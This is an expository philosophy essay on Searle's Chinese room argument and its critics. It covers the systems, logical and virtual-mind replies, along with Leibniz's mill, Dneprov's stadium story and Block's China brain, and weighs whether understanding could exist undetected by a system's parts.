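# Whether understanding can be present yet undetectable from within a system

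## The Chinese room and three ways a property can be hidden

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following written rules, well enough to pass for a native speaker. The person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program does not by itself produce understanding. Many critics accept that the person understands no Chinese but reject Searle's conclusion. They hold that understanding might still be present in the room, where the person inside cannot detect it. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what "cannot detect" means, since the phrase has more than one meaning.

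### Searle's scenario

Searle's target was a set of programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program Searle used as his example as SAM, the "Script Applier Mechanism". These programs could fill in what a story left out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers say he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored representation of what ordinarily happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories.

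Searle proposed to test such a theory by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes. He imagined himself in the computer's place, locked in a room. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, which he might not be able to tell from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. A second batch arrives with English rules for matching its symbols to those of the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols by their shapes alone. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

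Searle also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To a reader outside, his Chinese and English answers are equally good, but he understands only the English. Since he is doing everything that Schank's computer does, he concludes that the computer understands no more Chinese than he does. He thinks the argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's work and applies to any program that simulates a human mental ability.

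The person in the room is the *operator*. The operator, rule book, stored symbols and working notes together make up the *system*. Much of the later argument concerns the difference between the operator and the system.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it prints "4". According to Searle, the machine turns one string of shapes into another without understanding that "4" means four, or that it means anything. The operator in the Chinese room likewise puts the right Chinese symbols in order without knowing that they are about hamburgers.

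*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and it has no special connection with intending. A desire for chocolate and a thought about Manhattan both have intentionality, but a vague anxiety with no object does not.

Searle used the term *strong AI* for the view that the right program is enough for having a mind, so a computer running it would literally understand. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful for studying the mind, as they are for studying the weather.

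Strong AI draws on a more general doctrine, *functionalism*, which defines mental states by what they do, whatever they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares mental states to doorstops, which can be bricks or rubber wedges as long as they hold the door. Similarly, a functionalist can allow that an extraterrestrial with no neurons feels pain, if something in it plays the role that pain plays in people. Strong AI is associated with the computational version of functionalism, which defines mental states by their role in processing information.

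Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees, but he dismissed this as an objection because his argument needed only clear cases. He understood English, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all.

### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the case against strong AI into what it calls the narrow argument. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
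2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 commits the defender of strong AI to a claim about everything that runs the program, and a single exception refutes a claim about everything. The conclusion is also fairly modest. It denies that a program is *sufficient* for understanding. On whether programs contribute anything at all to human understanding, Searle wrote that his example suggested they were irrelevant but did not demonstrate it. (He later used the room to support an axiom, that syntax is not enough for semantics, from which he derived broader conclusions.)

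The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, and the only support for that premise is the operator's own report. His behaviour does not support it, because the Chinese answers are by stipulation as good as a native speaker's. If anything, they give an observer at the door evidence against it. A description of the rules and the paper does not support it either, since whether that sort of machinery can understand is what is in dispute. Searle finds it obvious that he does not understand the Chinese stories because he compares what the Chinese is like for him with what the English is like. Someone could check by asking him in English what the Chinese story was about, and he would have no answer. But this check relies on the same person and again measures only what he can tell.

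People ordinarily give such reports great weight, which philosophers call *first-person authority*, and we would normally believe a monolingual English speaker who said he didn't know Chinese. But reaching a conclusion about computers from his report takes two further inferences. He first infers "I do not understand Chinese" from "I can find no understanding of Chinese in myself", which fails if a person can understand without being able to tell. He then infers that "nothing here understands Chinese", which fails if the operator is only a component of whatever does the understanding. Proponents of the systems reply challenge this second inference by arguing that the whole system understands although the operator does not. The philosopher Jack Copeland also challenges it in his logical reply, arguing that nothing about the system's understanding follows from the operator's lack of it.

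The opening move may not be enough to support premise 2, because the operator cannot produce one answer without the rule book and a stack of notes. He looks more like the processor inside a larger machine than the thing that runs the program. The Yale group had not settled whether it was the computer or the program that understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1978 paper by Schank credited the computer with understanding in its title and the program in its text. Searle responded by having the operator memorise the rules and the symbols, so that no part of the system remains outside him.

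### Hidden from a part, from the subject, from everyone

A property is *hidden from a part* when the whole has it but one of its components cannot detect it. At some football matches, for example, the spectators in one stand hold up coloured cards that together form the club's crest. A spectator in that stand sees only the back of a card and the people in front, but anyone on the far side of the ground can see the crest.

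"The Game", a 1961 Russian story by Anatoly Mickevich, applies the same arrangement to language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the forerunners of the Chinese room. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student does small sums on binary numbers from one neighbour and passes the results to another. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist takes this to prove that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. But the students' ignorance cannot prove that, because each student would have been just as ignorant whether or not the stadium as a whole understood Portuguese.

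A property is *hidden from the subject* when the thing that has it cannot detect it by introspection, that is, by attending to its own states. For example, a person can have high blood pressure for years without feeling it, even though it can be measured with a cuff in a minute. In the Chinese room, understanding would be hidden in this way if the operator, or the system, understood Chinese but could not tell by introspection.

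Searle considered something close to this and rejected it. He holds that the symbols used by the machine that prints "4" have no interpretation as far as the machine is concerned, so its problem is not a lack of second-order information about how to interpret them. The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't tell us how to classify a given case. If an operator could grasp the meanings without being aware of it, he would give the same report as an operator who grasped nothing.

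A property is *hidden from everyone* when no observer, inside or outside, could detect it by any test. Undisputed examples are hard to find, for obvious reasons. The usual candidate is whether a ripe tomato looks the same to two people. Both call it red and both can pick it out from the leaves. Each knows how it looks to himself or herself, but neither of them, and no third party, can lay the two experiences side by side. (Anyone who expects brain science to settle the question one day will say that the answer is merely hidden for now.)

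These conditions do not always occur together. The crest is hidden from the spectators who make it but visible across the pitch. High blood pressure is hidden from the person who has it, although nerve endings in the artery walls respond to it continuously. Toothache is hard for the sufferer to miss, but no single nerve cell detects it. So even if some component cannot detect a property, the whole might, and neither finding settles whether an outside test would reveal it. A property hidden from everyone would also be hidden from its subject and its parts, since they are among the observers, but the examples of football crowds and blood pressure cannot establish that any property is hidden from everyone.

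It follows that Searle's critics need different arguments depending on what they think does the understanding. Those who attribute understanding to the system need only claim that the operator, as one part of it, has a limited view, while those who attribute it to the operator have to overturn first-person authority, which is much harder. Both also need a positive reason to think that the understanding exists, and here the debate can drift, without anyone intending it, towards an understanding that is hidden from everyone. Searle rejects fluent answers as proof of understanding because the adequacy of the Turing test (Alan Turing's proposal to count a machine as intelligent if it passes for human in typed conversation) is one of the points at issue. His critics reject the operator's report as proof that understanding is absent. If both are right, and nobody finds another test, there is no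 more reason to believe that the understanding exists than to believe that it doesn't.

### Turing's paper machine

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report that described a "paper machine", a person who does the work of a computer by following written rules with pencil, paper and eraser. *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) quotes the chess experiment that ends the report. The experiment needs two rooms and three people: A and C, who are rather poor chess players, and B, who operates a paper machine for chess. C plays a game against either A or the machine, with moves passed between the rooms, and may find it difficult to tell which opponent it is. Turing added that he had done a less tidy version of this experiment.

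The rules that he and the economist David Champernowne devised in the same year, known as Turochamp, are simple enough to follow blindly. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes them. The operator follows up each promising move at least until no further capture is immediately possible, and then scores the position. A pawn counts 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. In a smaller adjustment, the operator adds the square root of the number of moves open to each of most pieces. To account for the king's exposure, the operator imagines a queen on the king's square, counts the squares it could reach, and subtracts the square root of that number. The operator then plays the move with the best score. Turing did the calculations by hand, taking roughly half an hour a move, and in 1952 lost a recorded game to his colleague Alick Glennie.

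Turing knew chess and recommended that B know it too, so as to work faster, but the recorded game shows the drawback. In 2004 the software company ChessBase turned the rules into a working program, which departed from Turing's moves in ten places, starting with the first. By the rules, advancing the king's pawn one square scores 4.4 and advancing it two squares scores 4.2, because the longer step gains 0.2 more for the pawn but loses 0.4 more for exposing the king. Turing moved it two squares, as chess players commonly do. The programmer, Mathias Feist, concluded that Turing had dismissed the shorter step without calculating it, since a chess player could see that the king's safety did not matter yet. If so, Turing's own understanding of chess affected the machine's play while he was acting as its operator.

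An operator who knew nothing about the game would remove that problem, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person alone in a closed room follows an instruction book, pushes strings such as "N-KB3" under the door and receives similar strings in return. The person doesn't know that the strings are chess moves, or even that chess exists. Someone outside moves the pieces on a board. The example raises the question of who, if anyone, is playing chess.

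The operator does not seem to be the one playing chess. Players try to win, and the operator has no notion of winning, could not say who was ahead, and would honestly deny ever having played. Yet the opponent outside is in a real contest, and may lose a queen or resign. Turing is a possible candidate, but a weak one, because he need not know that the game is taking place. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) records that he based the rules on an analysis of his own thinking at the board, but he also held that a program could outplay its author through speed alone. The best remaining candidate is the system, since the operator, the book and the notes together produce moves that answer the opponent's and tend towards a win. On that view, the playing is hidden from the operator, who carries out every step, but the opponent can see it by looking at the board. If the operator learned the truth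 halfway through, the earlier moves would still have been part of a game.

The step from chess to Chinese is less secure. Searle could accept everything in the last paragraph, because he already allows that his adding machine has calculating capacities but no intentionality, and he could say the same of a chess-playing system. His position is consistent as long as a system's moves settle whether it plays chess but its outputs don't settle whether it understands. A functionalist will answer that understanding is also a matter of what a state does, so the chess room is a fair model of the Chinese room. The operator's ignorance cannot settle this dispute, because the operator is equally ignorant in both rooms.

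Turing separated performance from feeling. In an essay on chess published in 1953, he wrote that he believed a machine could answer questions so well that nobody could distinguish its answers from a person's. But he would never know whether a machine could have feelings, any more than he could be quite certain that another person felt as he did. Copeland infers that for Turing, whether machines can think did not depend on whether they can feel. Turing was judging from outside, and a machine that had feelings might be well aware of them whatever he could establish, so his doubt does not support the idea of a property hidden from everyone. If the system is what would do the understanding in the Chinese room, being inside the room does not make the operator the one who understands, and the operator may have no better access to the system's understanding than Turing had to a machine's feelings.

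## What a part, or a visitor inside, can tell about the whole

Searle's conclusion covers everything in the Chinese room, but his evidence comes from one component, the operator. Defenders of the most common objection, the *systems reply*, grant that the operator understands no Chinese but hold that the whole system does. Searle associated this reply with Schank's colleagues at Yale. On the defenders' view, the operator is like a computer's central processor, which carries out instructions but which nobody expects to understand anything by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply as a complaint that Searle's example encourages us to focus on the wrong agent.

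Some defenders go further, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards the operator as an insignificant implementer and holds that a system that appears able to understand Chinese would have to understand it. On this view, fluent answers are enough for understanding, which Searle denies. But one can object to Searle's reasoning without accepting Kurzweil's view.

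### From the operator to the system

Copeland (1993), in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, makes a smaller claim, his *logical reply*. He finds in Searle's original argument a premise about the operator, that no amount of symbol handling enables him to understand Chinese, and a conclusion about the system, that no amount of his symbol handling enables the system to understand it either. Copeland compares this to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner hasn't. Both arguments have the same form:

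1. *a* is a part of *W*.
2. *a* does not have property *P*.
3. Therefore *W* does not have property *P*.

A form of argument is valid only if there is no case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. If the company sells pyjamas to Seoul, there is such a case, so the form is invalid.

The narrow argument against strong AI is still valid. The invalid step is in the support for its second premise, that Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. If running the program takes the whole room, a report about the operator is not enough to establish that premise.

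Copeland objects only that the operator's ignorance doesn't establish that the room lacks understanding. He doesn't have to claim that the room understands, since an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. In fact, he thinks Searle is right that SAM, the Yale program, understands nothing, and he agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question.

Robert Damper raises two objections to this in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*. The first concerns a later version of Copeland's comparison, about an employee and an organisation with taxable assets in Japan. Damper points out that the law creates such organisations to act as proxies for individuals, and that a Chinese room is nothing like that. This is true, but I need a counterexample to resemble the room only in its form.

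His second objection is that the systems reply already includes the logical reply if it means only that understanding *could* reside in the whole system. Whether it does depends on what "could" means. It may mean that Searle's argument doesn't rule this out, which is Copeland's point. Or it may mean that a system of this kind is capable of understanding, which needs its own argument.

A better objection to the pyjama case is that the company has other staff, one of whom did sell the pyjamas, whereas the other components of the Chinese room are paper and ink, which nobody thinks understand Chinese. Searle could therefore use a stronger principle, that if *no* part of a thing has a property, the thing doesn't have it either. This is false as a general principle too, since a wall may weigh five tonnes even though no brick in it weighs one. It might still hold for mental properties, and several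 philosophers and one science fiction writer have tried to find out by imagining what someone inside a thinking machine would see.

### A visitor among the wheels

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine whose structure made it think, sense and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. Leibniz argued that the visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that we should look for perception in a simple substance, one without parts, and not in a machine.

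The visitor can inspect every wheel, and so is better placed than Searle's operator. Even so, the visitor's failure to find perception in the machine would be a poor reason to conclude that there is none. A visitor to a giant mechanical calculator would see only toothed wheels turning, even if the machine were in the middle of a long division. The same argument would also imply that brains don't think, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a visitor to an enlarged brain would see, at best, squirts of neurotransmitters. Leibniz was happy to accept that conclusion, but Searle holds that brains are machines that think.

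Leibniz's defenders deny that his argument depends on the visitor's failure to observe mental states. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, finds no basis in the text for that reading, which he attributes to Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland. On his account, the mill adds no premise and instead reminds the reader how little a mechanical explanation can draw on. A letter that Leibniz drafted to Pierre Bayle in 1702 supports this, because it denies that a better view would help. Leibniz wrote that eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies would get us no further, and that we would look in vain for the origin of perception even in a watch, where all the parts are visible.

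With the mill taken out, the argument that Lodge describes runs roughly as follows:

1. Mechanical matter has only size, shape and motion, and whatever follows from them.
2. A thing has no natural properties except those that its essence can explain.
3. Size, shape and motion cannot explain perception.
4. Therefore mechanical matter does not perceive.

Leibniz held something like the second premise as early as 1669, when he wrote that we must not attribute to bodies properties whose cause we cannot derive from their essence. Many of his opponents would also have accepted the second premise, so most of the dispute concerns the third.

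Duncan (2012), in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, thinks that Leibniz supported the third premise in two ways. In the letter to Bayle, he relied on his own definition of perception as the expression of many things in one simple thing. "Expression" here means roughly a match of structure, like that between a map and a city. A mirror can hold an accurate image of a face without perceiving it, and traces in the brain aren't perceptions either, since a brain has parts just as a mirror does. This explains why Leibniz thought the materialist John Toland was wrong, but it would hardly have persuaded Toland, who had no reason to accept the definition. In the *New Essays*, written in answer to John Locke, Leibniz appealed instead to what we can conceive. He argued that nobody can conceive of sizes, shapes and motions combining to produce a thing that thinks, so thought is not natural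 to matter.

It is uncertain which of these arguments lies behind the *Monadology*. Duncan favours the argument from inexplicability, because he thinks Leibniz is arguing *for* the definition at that point and so cannot assume it. Lodge suspects that the argument there also rests on the unity of perception. He points out that Leibniz himself wrote that merely saying one cannot conceive a thing does not prove it impossible. Lodge also finds passages in which Leibniz's reason is that perception is active and matter passive, and Rozemond (2019), in *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, bases the mill argument on that contrast.

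On any of these readings, Copeland's logical reply doesn't refute Leibniz, who infers nothing from the ignorance of a component. He claims that even complete knowledge of the parts and their motions would not explain perception. But this claim has its own problems. If whatever perceives must be without parts, then neither the Chinese room nor the brain can perceive. The argument from inexplicability also has a bad record. As Duncan notes, Leibniz used the same form of argument a few lines earlier in the *New Essays* to show that matter has no natural power of gravitational attraction, because nobody could conceive of a mechanical explanation for it. Newton was, in a good sense, right about that and Leibniz wrong. This suggests that people are not very good at telling what is inexplicable from what they cannot yet explain. Leibniz could still be right about the mind, since adding gravity and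 other forces to the mill may not make thought any easier to explain.

### Components that do a job without knowing it

In *The Game* (1961), a story Anatoly Mickevich published under the name A. Dneprov, the observers are themselves parts of the machine. The 1,400 players are delegates to a congress of young mathematicians, and their professor, Zarubin, has arranged them on the grass of a stadium as a copy of a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegation holds the program, the Ukrainians have the rules of grammar and the Russians have the dictionary, though none of them knows it. The narrator's only job is to receive binary numbers and pass on the first four digits of each. By the third hour, the narrator has processed at least seventy numbers and finds the game pretty dull.

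A student from Saratov, hot and dizzy, walks out before the end. The next day, Zarubin reads out the translated sentence, and its last word is "ekkedt" instead of "effort". Her neighbours see her leave, but they have no way of knowing that words are involved, let alone that she has spoiled one.

A player on the field can see a few neighbours and hear a number, which is too little to support Zarubin's conclusion that machines don't think. Golovin, a delegate, objects with the systems reply, nineteen years before Searle's paper. He says that the players acted as switches or neurons, and that nobody ever claimed each neuron has its own thoughts, because a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Golovin sits down after Zarubin answers that, in that case, the air must have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to the machine's thinking elements.

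He gave up too soon, because the players didn't know about the translation either, and it still took place. Something isn't absurd just because the players didn't notice it. Zarubin adds that if people had no idea what they were doing, we can hardly expect thoughts from a device made of radio tubes. But this is another inference from parts to whole, and it would count equally against thought in a brain made of nerve cells. His best evidence, which he mentions only in passing, is that he wrote the translation program himself. An onlooker can explain the Russian sentence by the knowledge that went into the program, without supposing that the stadium understood anything.

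The philosopher Ned Block imagined a much larger crowd in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the entire population of China does the work of the neurons in a brain. Every citizen has a list of phone numbers. At a set time, certain citizens call the people on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls the people on their own list. Nobody needs to speak. The calls reproduce the pattern of neurons firing in the brain of someone who is, for example, in pain. If pain is whatever plays the role of pain, then China seems to be in pain.

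A citizen sees a telephone and a list, and feels no pain. As in the stadium, this doesn't show whether the population as a whole feels any. Block's case relies instead on the judgement of the reader, who surveys the arrangement from outside, knows exactly how it works, and has to say whether it is plausible that a population should be in pain when none of its members is. Copeland's logical reply doesn't answer this, because Block is asking for a direct judgement about the whole. How reliable such judgements are is a separate question. Block was also among the first to press the systems reply against Searle. The two positions are compatible, because his main concern in the China case was with how experiences feel, and someone can doubt that a telephone network feels pain while allowing that it might understand a sentence.

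Searle later argued against connectionism, the approach that replaces a list of instructions with a network of simple units exciting and inhibiting one another. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English and do the work of the units. Copeland suggests they might pass green tokens for excitation and red ones for inhibition. Searle held that the gym as a whole could not learn any Chinese. Copeland finds two bad inferences here. The first, from the people to the gym, repeats the mistake in the pyjama argument. The second, from the gym to the network it simulates, conflicts with Searle's own point that a simulation can lack a property of the original, as a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. So even if the gym doesn't understand Chinese, the network might.

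Copeland accepts that many people will feel sure the gym understands nothing. He doubts that this feeling bears on an exact simulation, in which the players would have to reproduce perhaps a thousand million million connections. No real crowd could do that, and he has no firm intuitions about a world where one could.

People disagree about whether any of these crowds understands anything as a whole. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole avoided this problem by using himself as the example, since everyone agrees that he understands English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and aware of being doused with neurotransmitters, firing, and squirting chemicals at its neighbours. None of them would understand English, so they would find it implausible that together they produced someone who did, and they would be wrong. Similarly,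 if all of them thought in Chinese, it would not follow that Cole did.

This example refutes the stronger principle, and because the property is understanding itself, no objection about company law applies. It doesn't depend on the fantasy, since real neurons don't understand English either. Searle has to accept the example because he thinks brains produce understanding. The fantasy adds only that the neurons have an opinion, and Cole concludes that we should not trust the intuitions of whatever implements a mind.

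But distrust of the neurons doesn't favour either side. A conscious liver cell would be equally sceptical that its liver understood English, and it would be right. If a component would report the same thing whether or not the whole understands, its report is not evidence. In the notation of probability, with *R* for the component's report and *U* for the hypothesis that the whole understands:

odds on *U* after the report = odds on *U* before × P(*R* | *U*) / P(*R* | not *U*)

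When the two probabilities on the right are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who thought it very unlikely that the Chinese room understood Chinese can still think so after hearing from the operator, but has gained no new evidence for that view.

### Persons and their parts

In 1988 the philosopher Margaret Boden accused Searle of a *category mistake*, the error of ascribing to one sort of thing a property that belongs only to another. She was discussing a version of the story in which Searle sits inside a robot and does the work of its brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, people, not their brains, see bean sprouts and understand English. A brain is the causal basis of intelligence but not its bearer, so it is a mistake to look for the robot's understanding in whatever serves as its brain. She added that the operator is a conscious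 agent, while a computer's processor is not. The story invites us to take the implementer's point of view, from which we naturally overlook the system as a whole.

Searle had already rejected this way of talking. In an earlier exchange with Daniel Dennett, which Copeland quotes, he found nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English, and compared denying it to claiming that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. The comparison is not decisive. What a stomach does to a pizza is plainly digestion, but it is less clear that a brain understands English rather than making it possible for a person to do so, which is the distinction Boden was drawing.

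Her charge has limits. The operator is a person, and persons can understand Chinese, so it is not a category mistake to say that he doesn't. The mistake is made only when someone treats his ignorance as the robot's. Her view also makes the systems reply harder to defend. If understanding belongs to persons, anyone who says that the room understands has to explain how a man, a book and a heap of notes amount to a person, or to something enough like one. A robot that sees and moves about is a more promising candidate, and Boden is among those who have endorsed a version of the reply that gives the computer a body.

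### Properties that do pass from parts to wholes

It is sometimes safe to argue from parts to wholes. If no part of a statue contains iron, the statue contains none. So it isn't enough to object to the form of Searle's inference, because he might be able to add the premise that understanding, like iron, can't be in the whole unless it is in some part.

Searle can't claim that a system never understands what its parts don't, because individual neurons don't understand anything and the brain does. He could restrict the claim to systems that only handle symbols by their shape, and argue that the brain is different because it has causal powers that a formal program leaves out. That would be consistent, but then his claim about programs rules out understanding in the room, and the operator's ignorance only illustrates it.

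Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, attacks the premise Searle adds to get from the operator to computers in general, which is that if the operator lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states, then syntax is not enough for mental content. Shaffer describes a possible world, otherwise like ours, in which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The operator in that world might understand nothing because his own system is not rich enough, yet the syntax of a richer system would still be enough for mental content. Searle's premise is therefore not a truth of logic. Shaffer adds that emergent properties, such as liquidity, are common enough.

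I find this less damaging to Searle than it looks.

A critic can describe a world in which meaning emerges from syntax, but Searle will deny that such a world is possible. If the emergence depends on a special law of nature, he can say that the program was not enough by itself, since the same program would produce no meaning in a world without that law. Liquidity is also a favourable example for the critic. No single water molecule is liquid, but we can explain why water pours by how its molecules attract and slide past one another. No account of how handling symbols leads to understanding is as widely accepted. Functionalists propose that to understand is to be in states that play the right role, but the original dispute is about whether they are right.

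Even if Searle can find no premise to repair his inference, it doesn't follow that the room understands. Similarly, someone who learns that the cleaner's record proves nothing about the company would still have to look at its accounts to find out whether it sells pyjamas. The logical reply also applies to a filing cabinet. Strictly speaking, the fact that no drawer understands Chinese doesn't prove that the cabinet doesn't, but nobody concludes that it does. Defenders of the systems reply have to say what the room has that the cabinet lacks. The operator's failure to notice any understanding doesn't support their view either, but they can point to the fluent answers or to the organisation of the program that produces them.

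## The operator who memorises the program, and the possibility of a second mind

The systems reply works only if the operator is one part of something larger. Searle responded by changing the example so that the operator contains the whole system. In the *memorised room*, he learns the rule book and all the Chinese symbols by heart and does every calculation in his head. Searle adds that the operator could even work outdoors. Passers-by hand him questions in Chinese and he hands back excellent answers, still without knowing that any of the symbols refer to hamburgers.

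### Searle's answer in steps

Searle thought this answer quite simple, and felt somewhat embarrassed to give even that much to a theory he found so implausible. It has more steps than it seems to:

1. Once the operator has memorised everything, there is nothing in the system that is not in him.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. If a person does not understand something, no part of that person understands it.
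4. Therefore the memorised system does not understand Chinese.
5. Moving the program from paper into the operator's memory does not destroy any understanding.
6. Therefore the system in the original room did not understand Chinese either.

Searle leaves step 5 unstated, but he needs it to apply his conclusion to the original room, because the systems reply was about a man with a rule book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the step with a comparison. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, who has lost much of his memory and relies on a notebook instead. If a notebook can replace memory, then memory can presumably replace a notebook, and the operator should gain whatever abilities the larger system had. But the comparison also helps Searle's critics, because anyone who accepts it accepts that paper can be part of a mind.

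Searle doesn't think memorising the program can produce a second mind. Dennett, replying to him in The New York Review of Books, quotes a letter in which Searle maintains that a man with bits of paper is no different from the man alone, however big the program, because the paper adds nothing to the powers of his brain. Dennett answers that this misunderstands the systems reply, which never credited the man by himself with any new powers. Searle's argument also doesn't apply well to an operator who has memorised the rules. He must store them somewhere in his neurons, so the program is no longer only paper and changes his brain a great deal, though Searle can still say that it is the wrong sort of change.

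Step 1 has been described in two ways. Searle writes that the system is "just a part of" the operator, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarising him, describes the operator as becoming the entire system. The operator and the system are not identical, because he existed and spoke English before he learned any of the rules, and he could forget the whole program and still be himself. Searle's argument therefore depends on step 3. He could omit it if the two were identical, because whatever was true of one would be true of the other.

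### Whether a part can do what the person can't

Copeland's logical reply concerned an inference from a part to the whole, whereas step 3 goes from the whole to a part, so he needs a separate answer to it. According to Damper, Copeland thinks Searle relies on the principle that "if you can't do X, then no part of you can do X". In Copeland's counterexample, AI researchers take over a piece of a victim's brain, without the victim's knowledge, and use it to solve tensor equations. The victim can't solve these equations and would say so, but a part of the victim is solving them.

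Damper finds this scenario wildly implausible. He sympathises with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle against the systems reply and dismisses such inventions as "heroics". But implausibility is a weak objection here, because if the principle is supposed to hold for every person and every ability, one coherent case is enough to refute it. It is also implausible that a man could memorise a program for fluent conversation in Chinese.

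Copeland also has an example that doesn't involve tampering with a brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says in a 2002 paper that modules in ordinary brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls. Few cricketers could solve them on paper. But Searle could object that whatever moves the fielder's hands solves no equations, just as a planet moves as the equations of gravitation require without solving them. The stolen piece of brain is the better example in this respect, because the researchers use its output as solutions.

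However, neither example concerns understanding, so Searle could give up the general principle and keep step 3. He could say that solving equations is the sort of thing an adding machine does. To refute step 3 itself, his critics need an example of a person with a part that understands something the person doesn't.

They also make a more basic objection, that "the operator" can refer to two things once he has memorised the program. It might mean the whole human being, including everything that goes on in his brain. The Chinese system is then certainly part of him, but when he says in English that he understands no Chinese, he may not be speaking for all of himself, since the same human being will write in Chinese that he understands it perfectly. Or "the operator" might mean the English speaker, the subject whose beliefs and memories come out when he talks in English. His denial then has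 its usual authority about what *he* understands, but it is no longer obvious that the Chinese system is part of him rather than something else that runs on the same brain. Searle's argument needs an operator who both contains the system and can speak for it, and neither reading clearly meets both conditions.

Searle considered the suggestion that the man has two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that they are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols by rules written in English.

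This accurately describes what the English speaker knows about the Chinese symbols, but the dispute is over whether it also describes what the Chinese subsystem knows. If someone asked the subsystem in Chinese what a hamburger is, it would give a good answer about minced beef and a bun. Searle gives no weight to such answers because, he argues, if the right input and output with a program in between were enough for a mind, all sorts of subsystems that plainly don't think would turn out to think. The stomach, for example, takes in food and puts out something different, and one could describe the steps in between as a program. But his critics can require more than this, such as the ability to hold a conversation, which a stomach lacks.

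### A mind that the program produces

Defenders of the *virtual mind reply* hold that running a program may create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the system as a whole, and that this new mind would be the one that understands Chinese. They often compare it to a character in a video game. One console can run a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, but the console itself is neither clever nor stupid. The comparison explains how the mind would be distinct, but it doesn't show that the mind would understand Chinese, because video game characters don't actually understand anything.

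This reply changes the first premise of the narrow argument, that anything running the right program comes to understand Chinese. A defender of virtual minds says instead that running the program creates *someone* who understands Chinese. The operator is not a counterexample, because the new premise doesn't imply that he is the one who understands. Searle could fairly complain that he had not set out to refute this claim. But it is just as ambitious as the original, and if it were true, programming would still be a way of making minds.

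The reply dates from 1980, the same year as the argument, when the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested that if a mind were split so that one part merely did the housekeeping for the other, each part might have experiences of its own, perhaps on a different time scale. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher objected that Searle assumed, without argument, that no other mind could be based on his mental processes without his knowing. They thought the second mind might even find out about him. If the program used information about its surroundings, that mind could draw conclusions from Searle's behaviour and other people's remarks about him, while he still thought he was alone.

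Searle replied that he assumed no such thing, and that for all he knew, another mind could be based on his. He did assume that nobody can understand Chinese without knowing what any Chinese words mean, and he applied this to subsystems as well as to himself. But if a second mind could exist in him unnoticed, his own ignorance of Chinese can't show that there isn't one. He has to rely instead on his claim that handling symbols by their shape never gives them meaning, which doesn't depend on his having memorised the program.

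In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the operator Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll, after the characters in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese. McCarthy thought that Jekyll would understand it, provided that the process met certain other conditions for understanding. He also noted a difference from the story, where Jekyll and Hyde take turns with one body. In Searle's case, Hyde *interprets* the program that specifies Jekyll, in the programmer's sense that he reads each instruction and carries it out, so Jekyll is active only while Hyde is working.

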